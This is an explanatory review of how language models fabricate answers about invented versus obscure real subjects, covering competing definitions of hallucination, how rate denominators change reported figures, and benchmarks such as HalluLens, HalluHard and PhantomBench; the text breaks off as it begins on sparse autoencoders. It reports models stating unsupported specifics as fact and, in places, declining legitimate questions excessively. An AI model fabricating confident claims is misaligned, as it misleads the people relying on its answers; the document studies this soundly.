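# How language models fabricate about real but partly known facts and about fictional or absent ones

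## Kinds of missing fact and what counts as fabrication

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text piece by piece, each time picking a continuation that their training has made likely. They answer factual questions in fluent prose but sometimes make up the answer, which is commonly called hallucination. This happens with questions about things that don't exist and about real things the model only partly knows. Researchers like to test models with invented names because they are easy to create and any details a model gives about them must be made up. But people outside laboratories presumably ask mostly about real things, so it matters whether a model that performs well on invented names also performs well on obscure real ones. The answer depends largely on what counts as a missing fact and what counts as a made-up answer.

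### Weights and prompt

A model can draw a fact from its weights or from its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts the next word well. They contain the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club only in the sense that they make "Boardwalk" a likely continuation of suitable text, not as an encyclopedia entry. Training data end at some date, and the weights contain no later facts unless the developer trains the model again.

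The prompt is the user's question plus any documents that the user or a search tool has supplied. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call a model parametric if it works from its weights alone, and tool-augmented if it can consult a search engine or a similar source.

### How a fact can be missing

Suppose a model is asked who wrote "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Sediment Networks", which is a made-up title, and who wrote a real paper, cited by a dozen later ones, on an equally narrow subject. It answers each question with a pair of surnames and gets both wrong. The answers look alike, but the missing facts are different, because only the real paper has authors to name.

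The invented paper is a fictional entity, made up for a test and with no real counterpart. (Sherlock Holmes is fictional in the everyday sense, but he does not belong here because the training data contain plenty about him.) A paper that appeared a month after the training data end leaves the model in much the same position. That paper is real and has authors, but the weights cannot hold anything about it. Both are cases of an absent fact, a fact about a subject on which neither the training data nor the prompt has any information. Only someone outside the model can tell the two cases apart, so the model can safely reply "I have no record of that paper" but not "That paper does not exist", which would be false of the new paper.

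A model has partial knowledge of a subject when it has some true information about it but not the detail asked for. This can happen with a paper that only a dozen others cite, which is a niche entity, a real subject that appears rarely in training data. The model may have seen the title in a few reference lists and learned the topic and rough year, but not who wrote it. Yona and colleagues concentrate on questions of this sort, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

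A model can have the same gap even when the subject is famous. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of test questions built mostly at Meta, includes one about who played flute on George Harrison's 1973 album "Living in the Material World". A model can have learned a lot about the album and the singer without learning who played the flute.

A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish such facts from ones the model never learned. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, presenting each fact in several forms, eight times per form. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if it is right more than half the time in at least one setting that resembles the training text, such as the original article cut off just before the answer.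 It knows the fact only if it is also right more than half the time on each of four plain questions about it. Two of those questions are reversed, so they give the Boardwalk club and ask for Oasis.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Even when the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, they could not recall 11–12%. Rarity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

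It is doubtful how far this applies to the paper with a dozen citations, because every fact in the test came from Wikipedia. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and most papers with twelve citations have no page there. Still, the result means a wrong answer about a niche entity is only weak evidence that the model never learned the fact.

The prompt can also lack the needed fact. For example, a user might paste in the abstract and introduction of the real paper, without the author line, and ask who wrote it. The text is relevant to the question but does not contain enough information to answer it, which researchers call insufficient context.

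The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts facts in another way, by how the model responds to different wordings of a question. The model gets some facts right under every wording tried, meaning that it gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold each time. It gets others right under only some wordings. A third group consists of facts that people know but no wording gets the model to produce, and a fourth consists of facts that nobody knows. The little-cited paper's authorship could fall into any of the first three groups. The invented paper's authorship fits none of the four, because there is no fact to know.

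### Making things up and declining to

A fabrication is a specific claim that a model states as fact without support from anything it learned or was given. If a model is asked who wrote a paper, "probably some academics" is too vague to be a fabrication, and a name that the model marks as a guess is not stated as fact. An answer can be correct and still be a fabrication, as when the model has no information about who wrote the paper, says "Chen", and happens to be right.

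Abstention is declining to give the requested fact, for example by answering that it is unknown or that the subject may not exist. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer and lists five kinds of wording for it: stating that the model cannot assist, disputing the question itself, laying out several views without choosing one, answering with a cautious disclaimer because of a perceived risk, and stating that the model doesn't know. For a question about authorship, the relevant kinds are disputing the question and stating a lack of knowledge.

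In partial abstention, the model states what it knows and declines to answer the rest, as in "That is a paper on sediment transport from around 2015; I don't know who wrote it." *Know Your Limits* uses the term for nearly the opposite behavior, in which the model declines to answer and then guesses anyway, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…" Comparing studies of partial abstention therefore requires checking which behavior each study measured.

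A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "Who wrote it?" presupposes that the paper exists and that somebody wrote it, which is true of the real paper but not the invented one. A model that knows a little about the real paper should answer what it can and abstain on the rest. If asked about the invented one, it should question the premise, or at least say that it has no record of such a paper. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests in which the right response is often not to answer, includes questions with false premises. The models it covers often gave a definite answer to these when they should have pointed out the wrong assumption.

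### The dispute over "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning more than once. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where researchers applied it to output unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarisation, it came to cover anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots, which often have no source document, its meaning broadened to false statements in general.

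HalluLens rejects that last step. Bang and colleagues keep the idea of a source and treat a chatbot's training data and prompt as its sources. They call a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the prompt. They treat factuality, meaning whether a statement is true of the world, as a separate matter.

Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Olympics. Late in 2024, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo, in 2021, as the latest Summer Games. The answer is false because Paris held the Games that summer, but it agrees with what the model learned, so HalluLens counts this as a factual error, not a hallucination. A model hallucinates if it describes the collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. It also hallucinates if a user asks what a document says about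 the 2024 Games and it answers "Paris" when the document puts them somewhere else, even though Paris is the true answer.

Most of the literature defines hallucination by comparing output with the truth, either alone or in combination with the provided context. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) observes that existing work applies the word to any factually incorrect or nonsensical output. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), counts content as hallucinated if it is factually incorrect or not grounded in the provided context. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the strictest definition, a formal one in which a ground-truth function *f* assigns each input *s* a single correct output *f(s)*, and a model *h* hallucinates if, at every stage of training, *h(s)* differs from *f(s)* for at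 least one input. If the correct output for the real paper is its authors' names, "I don't know" also differs from it. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts abstaining as a hallucination, which a test of honesty surely should not do.

Here is how the verdicts come out when somebody asks who wrote the real paper, the one with a dozen citations:

| What happens | Measured against the truth | By HalluLens's definition | Fabrication? |
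|---|---|---|---|
| The training data name the right authors; the model gives other names that nothing supports | Hallucination | Hallucination | Yes |
| A garbled reference list in the training data credits the wrong people; the model repeats them | Hallucination | No hallucination | No |
| The training data never name the authors; the model guesses and is right | No hallucination | Hallucination | Yes |
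| A document in the prompt gives the wrong authors; asked what it says, the model gives the right ones from memory | No hallucination | Hallucination | No |

The second row follows from HalluLens's rule that support from any part of the training data is enough. The third follows from HalluLens's definition, but its scoring would mark the lucky guess as correct because it grades short answers by comparing them with a reference answer.

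HalluLens makes a good argument that repeating a bad source and inventing a name are different faults with different remedies, and that judging answers only by their truth lumps them together. But its own standard is hard to apply because it depends on the training data, which developers of the leading models mostly do not publish. Bang and colleagues therefore have to assume what the data contains. They draw their real questions from Wikipedia, which they take to be in the training data of most advanced models, and use invented names to test for unseen subjects. The little-cited paper falls between these cases, because nobody outside the developer can say whether the training data named its authors, even though anyone can check their names on the paper's first page.

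*Rethinking Hallucinations* suggests checking consistency as a partial way round this. It separates falsehoods that a model repeats persistently, because its training text was outdated or flawed, from random but plausible-sounding ones. A model that learned the wrong authors from a garbled reference list should name the same people however the question is worded, while a model that is guessing should give different names. Yona and colleagues point out that models also make some errors with high internal confidence, so consistency is only a clue.

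Yona and colleagues propose defining a hallucination as a *confident* error, so "it may have been Chen, but I'm not sure" doesn't count as one, even if Chen had nothing to do with the paper. They also require the hedge to match the model's actual uncertainty about that particular answer. If a model hedges every answer equally, its hedges don't help the reader judge which answers to trust.

Liu and colleagues would rather have everyone state their assumptions than agree on a single standard. They say every definition of hallucination already contains a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). In their example, a model is told in its prompt that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address.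 A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text provided, while someone working on open question answering might call it correct.

Their scheme also labels a claim "unknown" if the reference world does not determine whether it is true or false, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Other definitions are stricter. In an example from the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The survey counts the date as a hallucination because it is not in the reference text, while acknowledging that it may be true.

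This could easily skew a comparison between fictional and obscure real subjects. Suppose the tester's reference world is a database of well-known papers. Any author a model gives for an invented title is counted as false, because the tester knows the paper does not exist. But if the model names the wrong author for a little-cited paper that is missing from the database, the tester marks the answer "unknown" and does not count it as a fabrication. The model would then look more honest about obscure real papers than it is.

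### The denominator

A hallucination rate is the share of responses or claims that a study counts as hallucinated. People who agree on what a hallucination is can still report very different rates from the same answers, because they divide by different totals.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its wrong answers are 30% of all questions, 43% of the 70 it attempted, and 50% of the 60 it did not answer correctly. HalluLens reports wrong answers as a share of attempts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides by the questions not answered correctly. Its graders sort answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the rate is incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

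The choice matters most when models differ in how readily they decline. HalluLens's results for two 2024 models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia show how much it matters. The first two rates for each model can be calculated from its published refusal rate and the share of its attempted answers that were wrong. The last also requires the number of right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered rightly |
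|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30% | 43% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 8 | 83 | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 43 | 4 | 43% | 45% | 91% |

The small Llama model and GPT-4o are about equally bad when wrong answers are counted as a share of attempts, but GPT-4o is ten times worse when they are counted as a share of questions not answered correctly. Both figures are correct. The first rate helps a user judge how far to trust an answer the model has given. The second, which Jackson and colleagues use, describes what a model does when it lacks the answer. That is closer to the subject of fabrication, but the rate doesn't account for how often the model lacks the answer.

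Readers misinterpret the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In April 2026 the news site The Decoder reported, in *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, that the model had the highest accuracy of any on the benchmark, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These can't both be shares of all questions. GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37. A newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. By that definition, the model's correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. With the right denominator, it answered about 40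 in 100 questions wrong, and 54 minus 40 is close to the net score of 13 the newsletter reports.

Rates on this measure have since fallen far for some models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision without the easiest questions, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 54. Combined with its 11% rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly.

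Studies also differ in what they count, since one answer can contain a dozen claims and one citation can fail in two ways. HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations, checks whether a cited source exists and, separately, whether it supports what the model attributes to it. On research questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search on, the model cited real papers for claims they didn't support much more often than it cited papers that didn't exist.

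Some ways of calculating the error rate are uninformative for invented names. Nobody wrote "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Sediment Networks", so every attempt to name its author is wrong, and any model that attempts an answer has an error rate of 100% among its attempts. The share of all such questions that the model fails to decline is still informative, and HalluLens reports this share in its test with invented names. For real subjects, it reports the share of attempted answers that are wrong. These two figures measure different quantities, so a fair comparison has to count wrong answers out of all questions in both cases.

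## Fictional and obscure real subjects compared

The most direct way to compare the two cases is to ask the same question about a real but little-known work and about an invented one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) includes a short experiment that does this, alongside the benchmark's three-turn conversations. The experiment was meant to test whether models had done badly in those conversations because they were making things up or because niche knowledge is hard to state precisely.

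### The same questions about real and invented works

The experiment has 350 questions in seven sets of 50. The three sets on geography, history and science mix invented subjects with extremely obscure facts, so they can't separate the two cases. The other four sets cover research papers and artworks, with one set on invented items and one on niche real items in each field. The niche papers have fewer than 50 citations, and the niche artworks are by lesser-known artists who show in local galleries. The questions about papers follow five templates, covering the authors, their institution, the year, the journal and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).

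One invented title is "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", which a physicist could easily mistake for a real one. One of the real papers, about choosing plasma donors during the Covid-19 pandemic, has six citations.

In both fields, models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the niche ones, a gap Fan and colleagues call pronounced. They suggest that an invented title has no consistent presence in the training data, while a niche paper has usually left some traces. These traces put the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where a guess has some chance of being right.

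This is the closest to a controlled comparison, but it is small. With 50 questions in a set, chance alone could move one model's rate by as much as 14 percentage points either way, so the finding depends on several models showing the same pattern. The art sets may also match less closely than the paper sets. Two of the art questions that Fan and colleagues print as examples, one about the dimensions of a real work and one about the gallery that represents an invented one, don't use the wording of any of the five art templates they list.

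The amount of guessing also depends on the model and on whether its reasoning mode is on. GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning on than off, especially on niche items, so a model can abstain more on obscure real subjects without any change in what it learned in training. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

### Sixty thousand recombined names

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, so testing a model on invented names also indicates how it handles obscure real subjects. Their benchmark contains 62,411 invented concepts, of which about 36,900 are technical terms and 25,500 are named entities such as festivals, elections and accidents.

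They make the names by recombining parts of real ones from 17 source lists. For terms, they split words while keeping common prefixes and suffixes intact, then join the start of one word to the end of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". They then replace half the words in a real term with these invented words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

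To invent entity names, they find two- and three-word patterns that recur within a category, such as "Methods in" among conferences and "Battle for" among historical events. They then attach rarer words or phrases from the same category, producing names like "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

Some recombined names turn out to exist, so Jung and Gonen search for every candidate in Dolma, an open collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They try four capitalization patterns and discard any name that appears even once. A name that passes this filter could still fit something real, because the search only checks for those exact words in one collection. If newspapers had reported a real strike at Dock Hill under another phrase, "Dock Hill miners' strike" would still pass. The collection also stops in 2023, a limit that Jung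 and Gonen acknowledge.

They then ask models four questions about each name: whether it exists, what it means, and what date and place belong to it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each response abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that don't abstain. Abstention here includes admitting ignorance, suggesting that the user made a typing error, asking for context, and guessing from the parts of the name. An answer can therefore count as abstaining and still contain an invented detail about a related subject.

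Six fairly small open models answered questions about the whole collection. The rates below are percentages of all responses. The averages for date and place, and the overall averages for Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Date | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
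| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| All six | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

Questions about meaning produce twice as many hallucinations as questions about existence. Jung and Gonen take this as a sign that models fabricate more readily when a question presupposes that its subject exists. Gemma 3 raises the averages considerably, though. Without it, they fall to 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the explanation well, since it went wrong less often on dates and places than on existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date or place allows a narrower range of plausible answers than a question about meaning.

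Wording has a much larger effect on some other models, which were tested on a sample of the names. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, with little reasoning allowed, accepted 4.7% of invented entities as real when asked whether they existed. When asked where they were or took place, it failed to abstain 80.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.8% of invented terms as real but explained the meaning of 35%. Evidently, a model can answer as if a name were real even when it would have called the name doubtful if asked directly.

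Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably helped. On place questions about invented entities, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a rate of 3.7%, while the 70-billion-parameter model had a rate of 36.2%. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had a lower rate than Gemma on invented medical terms (47.2% against 90.1%), but the legal model SaulLM did worse on invented legal terms than the Mistral model it derives from (89.7% against 63.8%).

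A model could score perfectly on this test by declining every question. To check for that, Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Most models declined questions about invented concepts far more often than questions about common ones. But the models with the best scores on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, also tended to decline questions about common ones more often than other models did, so part of their success may come from declining more often in general.

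### How rates can move together and still differ

Jung and Gonen base their claim that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones on a comparison with real concepts that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. They tested eight models: the six in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma. They asked each model four types of question about two kinds of concept (terms and entities), for a total of 64 settings. In each setting, they measured how often the model abstained on invented, rare and common concepts.

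Across the settings, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated more strongly with the rate on rare concepts (0.755) than with the rate on common ones (0.322). Most models also declined in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. On common concepts, they were more likely to treat the concept as real and say that the requested detail didn't apply to it.

None of this means that a model abstains equally often on invented and rare concepts. Correlation depends only on whether two rates are high and low in the same settings. Take five made-up settings in which a model always declines more questions about invented concepts:

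| Setting | Invented concepts declined (%) | Rare concepts declined (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| B | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 30 |

The correlation, if *x* is the rate for invented concepts, *y* the rate for rare ones, and x̄ and ȳ their averages, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

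The distances from the average are 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 for invented concepts and 25, −10, 5, 0 and −20 for rare ones. The products of the paired distances sum to 800, and the squares sum to 1,000 for invented concepts and 1,150 for rare ones. So r = 800 / √(1,000 × 1,150), or about 0.75, almost exactly the figure Jung and Gonen report. Yet the invented concepts have the higher rate in every row, by 30 points on average. The formula subtracts each group's average, so moving every rare-concept rate up or down by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

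The results from PhantomBench and HalluHard are therefore compatible. Fan and colleagues find more abstention on invented items than on obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen find that models and question types with more abstention on invented concepts also have more on rare ones. This correlation supports using invented names to rank models by how readily they decline questions about rare subjects, but not to estimate how often they decline them.

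There are also two reasons to be cautious about the difference between 0.755 and 0.322. The 64 settings aren't independent observations, because each model contributes eight of them. And most models seldom decline questions about common concepts, which leaves little variation and could by itself make the correlation with common concepts look weak.

### Four kinds of unavailable answer

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built a dataset of 3,000 questions, 750 in each of four categories. In August 2026, they analysed 14 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 5 Sonnet, with search and reasoning turned off. The dataset shows both a strong correlation and a difference in level.

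| Category | What the question concerns | Unqualified correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated Entity (FEQ) | An invented person, organisation, place, scientific concept or work | 0%, by construction |
| Post-Cutoff Event (PCQ) | Something that became true after the model's training data end | 4.8% |
| Hyper-Niche True (HNQ) | A real fact with a source, but one that rarely appears in text | 23.6% |
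| Context-Conditioned (CCQ) | A value that the researchers have blanked out of a supplied document | 0%, by construction |

Şenol and colleagues give each model a score between 0 and 1 in each category. The score isn't a fabrication rate. It combines three quantities with fixed weights:

score = 0.30 × (share of responses that abstain or hedge) + 0.45 × (1 − share that are wrong and unqualified) + 0.25 × calibration

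Calibration here measures how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it answered without qualification.

Across the 14 models, scores on invented entities and hyper-niche facts correlate at 0.91. This is stronger than the relation in PhantomBench, but it uses combined scores, not abstention alone. Scores on invented entities and post-cutoff events correlate at 0.95, as one would expect if both are absent facts for the model.

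Yet the hyper-niche questions have the lowest average score of the four categories, 0.395. This is more striking than it looks, because they are also the questions with the most correct answers, and correct answers raise the score. Every response that neither abstains nor hedges is either right or wrong, so the formula can be rewritten as

score = 0.75 × (share that abstain or hedge) + 0.45 × (share that are correct and unqualified) + 0.25 × calibration

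On hyper-niche questions, correct answers contribute 0.45 × 0.236, or about 0.11, and the other two terms together contribute about 0.29. On invented entities, correct answers contribute nothing, but the average score is higher. So either the models abstained or hedged more on invented entities, or their calibration there was better by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first explanation is more likely, and it agrees with what Fan and colleagues found.

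The same arithmetic gives a minimum error rate. If calibration contributed nothing, the models would have abstained or hedged on at most 38.5% of hyper-niche questions. They answered 23.6% correctly without qualification, so they gave wrong, unqualified answers to at least 38%. This percentage is out of all hyper-niche questions, not just those the models attempted.

These figures depend on automatic labels with known faults. Two people independently coded 560 of the responses. Compared with the resolved human labels, the software understated restraint by about 14 percentage points, and it treated model families differently. The true share of wrong, unqualified answers could therefore be lower than calculated. If the software missed more hedges on hyper-niche questions than on questions about invented entities, the difference between those categories would shrink too.

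Models scored highest on the document questions, with an average of 0.679. Their scores on these questions had almost no correlation with their scores in the other categories (between −0.21 and 0.02), although the uncertainty is wide with 14 models. For example, Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on documents but tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on documents and first on invented entities.

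Şenol and colleagues put the missing values back into 259 documents and asked again. In 95.8% of the matched pairs, the model declined to answer when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was there, so its caution on documents isn't blanket refusal. No such control exists for the invented entities or the hyper-niche facts, so a model's high score on those could partly come from declining too much.

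### When an answer can be right

A model can be right about who wrote a rare paper, so fewer refusals on real subjects don't automatically mean more errors.

Suppose a model declines 70 of 100 questions about invented papers and 40 of 100 about niche ones, the averages in the made-up table above. It gives 30 wrong answers about the invented papers, because every attempt is wrong. It attempts 60 answers about the niche papers. If a third of those are right, it gives 40 wrong answers, more than for the invented papers. If two thirds are right, it gives only 20. The two cases break even when half the attempts are right. In general, errors are more frequent on niche subjects if

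(1 − share declined, niche) × (1 − share of attempts that are right) > 1 − share declined, invented

Jung and Gonen compare abstention on rare and invented concepts, so their correlation does not show how many of the answers about rare concepts were wrong. Fan and colleagues report both abstentions and hallucinations, so their comparison is more informative on this point, though it can still miss lucky guesses about real subjects.

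The inequality also shows why weak and strong models can give opposite results. A model that never declines to answer will always look worse on invented subjects, because it gets every question about them wrong but at least a few about real ones right. A model that has learned to decline most invented names can look worse on niche subjects, where familiar words still lead it to answer. The conclusion of a comparison could therefore easily depend on which kind of model it mostly includes.

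### How the name is made

HalluLens tested the same 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on both real and invented subjects. How the two compare depends on where the invented names come from. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 "mixed" names, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They checked the new names against the databases that supplied the parts.

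Language models invented another 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, such as the Storyhouse bookshop. Models often recognise their own invented names as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them, with the three taking turns in these roles. A name was kept only if a web search found no match.

Bang and colleagues report the false acceptance rate, the share of all questions on which the model treats the invented thing as real. All 13 models accepted mixed names as real more often than generated ones, with average rates of 58% and 24%. One passage in their discussion describes the difference the other way round, but their figures are clear.

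For six of the models, the table compares these rates with the share of HalluLens's short Wikipedia questions that each model answered wrongly, calculated as before from the published rates. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Wrong about Wikipedia facts | Accepted mixed names | Accepted generated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 11 | 2 |
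| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 66 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 66 | 48 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 75 | 95 | 78 |

Eleven of the 13 models gave wrong answers about Wikipedia facts more often than they accepted generated names. The two exceptions are both Mistral models, which hardly ever declined anything, as the inequality above would predict. The result mostly reverses for mixed names. Nine models accepted mixed names more often than they got Wikipedia facts wrong, two had nearly equal rates, and only the two Qwen models did worse on Wikipedia facts.

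Someone could therefore use the same models' results on the same benchmark to argue either that invented names understate errors about real subjects or that they overstate them. The benchmark isn't a clean test of either argument, because the Wikipedia pages range from prominent to obscure, and the questions about them ask for a single detail, while the questions about invented names ask for a general description. A false acceptance can also be quite cautious. In one, a Claude model described a non-existent plant, *Koponeniella brandegeei*, as native to Mexico and then said it could confidently provide little else.

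The models rank in much the same order on mixed names as on generated names, although their rates differ greatly between these two kinds of invented name. Bang and colleagues measure the agreement in order with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models. Their value of 0.59 means that 62 of the 78 pairs are in the same order in both tests and 16 are reversed.

Scientific names may be harder to reject because every part of them is real, the format is standard, and a model may have seen the genus name with other species. An invented bookshop offers fewer such cues. PhantomBench's recombined names fall between the two. In a small trial of 60 names, people rated its invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, at 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. For example, "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" has the right words for a conference but barely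 identifies a particular one. PhantomBench's invented technical terms showed no significant difference from real ones in plausibility or specificity.

In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 microbe names in four sets of 50 that varied in realism. The least realistic are pairs of English words, such as "Crimson Horizon", followed by pairs of Latin words. The next set pairs a real genus with an invented species name, as in *Escherichia phantasmus*, and the last pairs an invented genus with a real species name. The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed the model to say it had no information.

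The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of prompts, while the weakest did so on about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a partial hallucination, the rates range from about 0.5% to 92%. This measure is harsh on models answering the version with no option for ignorance, because "limited" is the lowest level of knowledge they can choose.

Easy names alone can't explain the low rates for the best models. Each set makes up a quarter of the prompts, so even if every error came from one set, its rate would be only about 2%. But Münch and colleagues measured whether models claim to know an entity, not whether they make up facts about it. GPT-OSS 20B seldom accepted that an invented entity existed when the user asked directly, but it usually supplied a location when the user asked for one. A model could pass the microbe test and still describe the metabolism of *Escherichia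 phantasmus* when a user asks about it.

### Models, wording and degrees of rarity

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies tested different models. PhantomBench compares rare and invented concepts mostly on open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, several of them from 2024. HalluHard makes its comparison on newer and generally larger models, such as GPT-5.2. Some of the small models, such as Gemma 3, answer almost any question about an invented concept, so they can't answer much more often about real ones. Models that decline more questions about invented names can show a larger gap between how often they answer about real and invented subjects.

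All of Fan and colleagues' questions about papers presuppose that the paper exists, so the presupposition cannot explain why abstention was higher for invented papers than for real ones. Wording can better explain differences between studies, because a test that asks "who wrote it?" can give very different results from one that asks "does it exist?", even with the same invented titles.

The studies also define obscure subjects differently. A rare concept in PhantomBench appears at most 15 times in more than two trillion tokens. A niche paper in HalluHard can have up to 49 citations, and its title normally appears in the reference list of each citing paper, which often has several copies online. Some of these niche papers are probably mentioned far more often than most of PhantomBench's rare concepts. If Fan and colleagues are right that traces in the training data lead models to guess, this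 effect should weaken as the traces become fewer, and models should treat a concept with three mentions much like an invented one. We would then expect very rare subjects to show the close relation that Jung and Gonen found, and slightly less rare ones to show the gap in HalluHard.

A test of this idea would vary rarity in steps and record abstentions and wrong answers at each step. Bang and colleagues tried something similar by placing invented businesses and events in cities and countries that books mention rarely, moderately or often. They report that models accepted these inventions least often in the places mentioned moderately. The result doesn't support their argument that models should be least sure about those places and so fabricate most there.

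## Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Fan and colleagues suggest that a few traces of a real paper in the training data lead a model to guess. If so, something inside the model must respond to those traces. The leading candidate is entity recognition, an internal signal that a name is familiar. This signal is separate from knowing any particular fact about the thing named, much as a person can recognise an actor's face without recalling any of the actor's films.

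The hypothesis is that whether a model abstains depends largely on whether it recognises the name. That would usually work well, because names that appear often in training text tend to come with facts. It would fail when the model has only partial knowledge. The title of the little-cited paper might register as familiar because it appeared in a few reference lists, and the model would then answer even though it never learned who wrote the paper. "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Sediment Networks" would register as unfamiliar, so the model would abstain.

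Answers alone can't confirm this, since a model that guesses because a name is familiar produces the same text as one that guesses for another reason. Several groups have therefore measured and altered models' internal states as they answer.

### Measuring and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer changes the list by adding to its values. The small open model Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. Researchers treat the list as a position in a space with one dimension per number. Many properties of the text seem to correspond to directions in this space, so a position further along one direction might mean a more positive sentiment.

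A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions. It learns to rewrite each list *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

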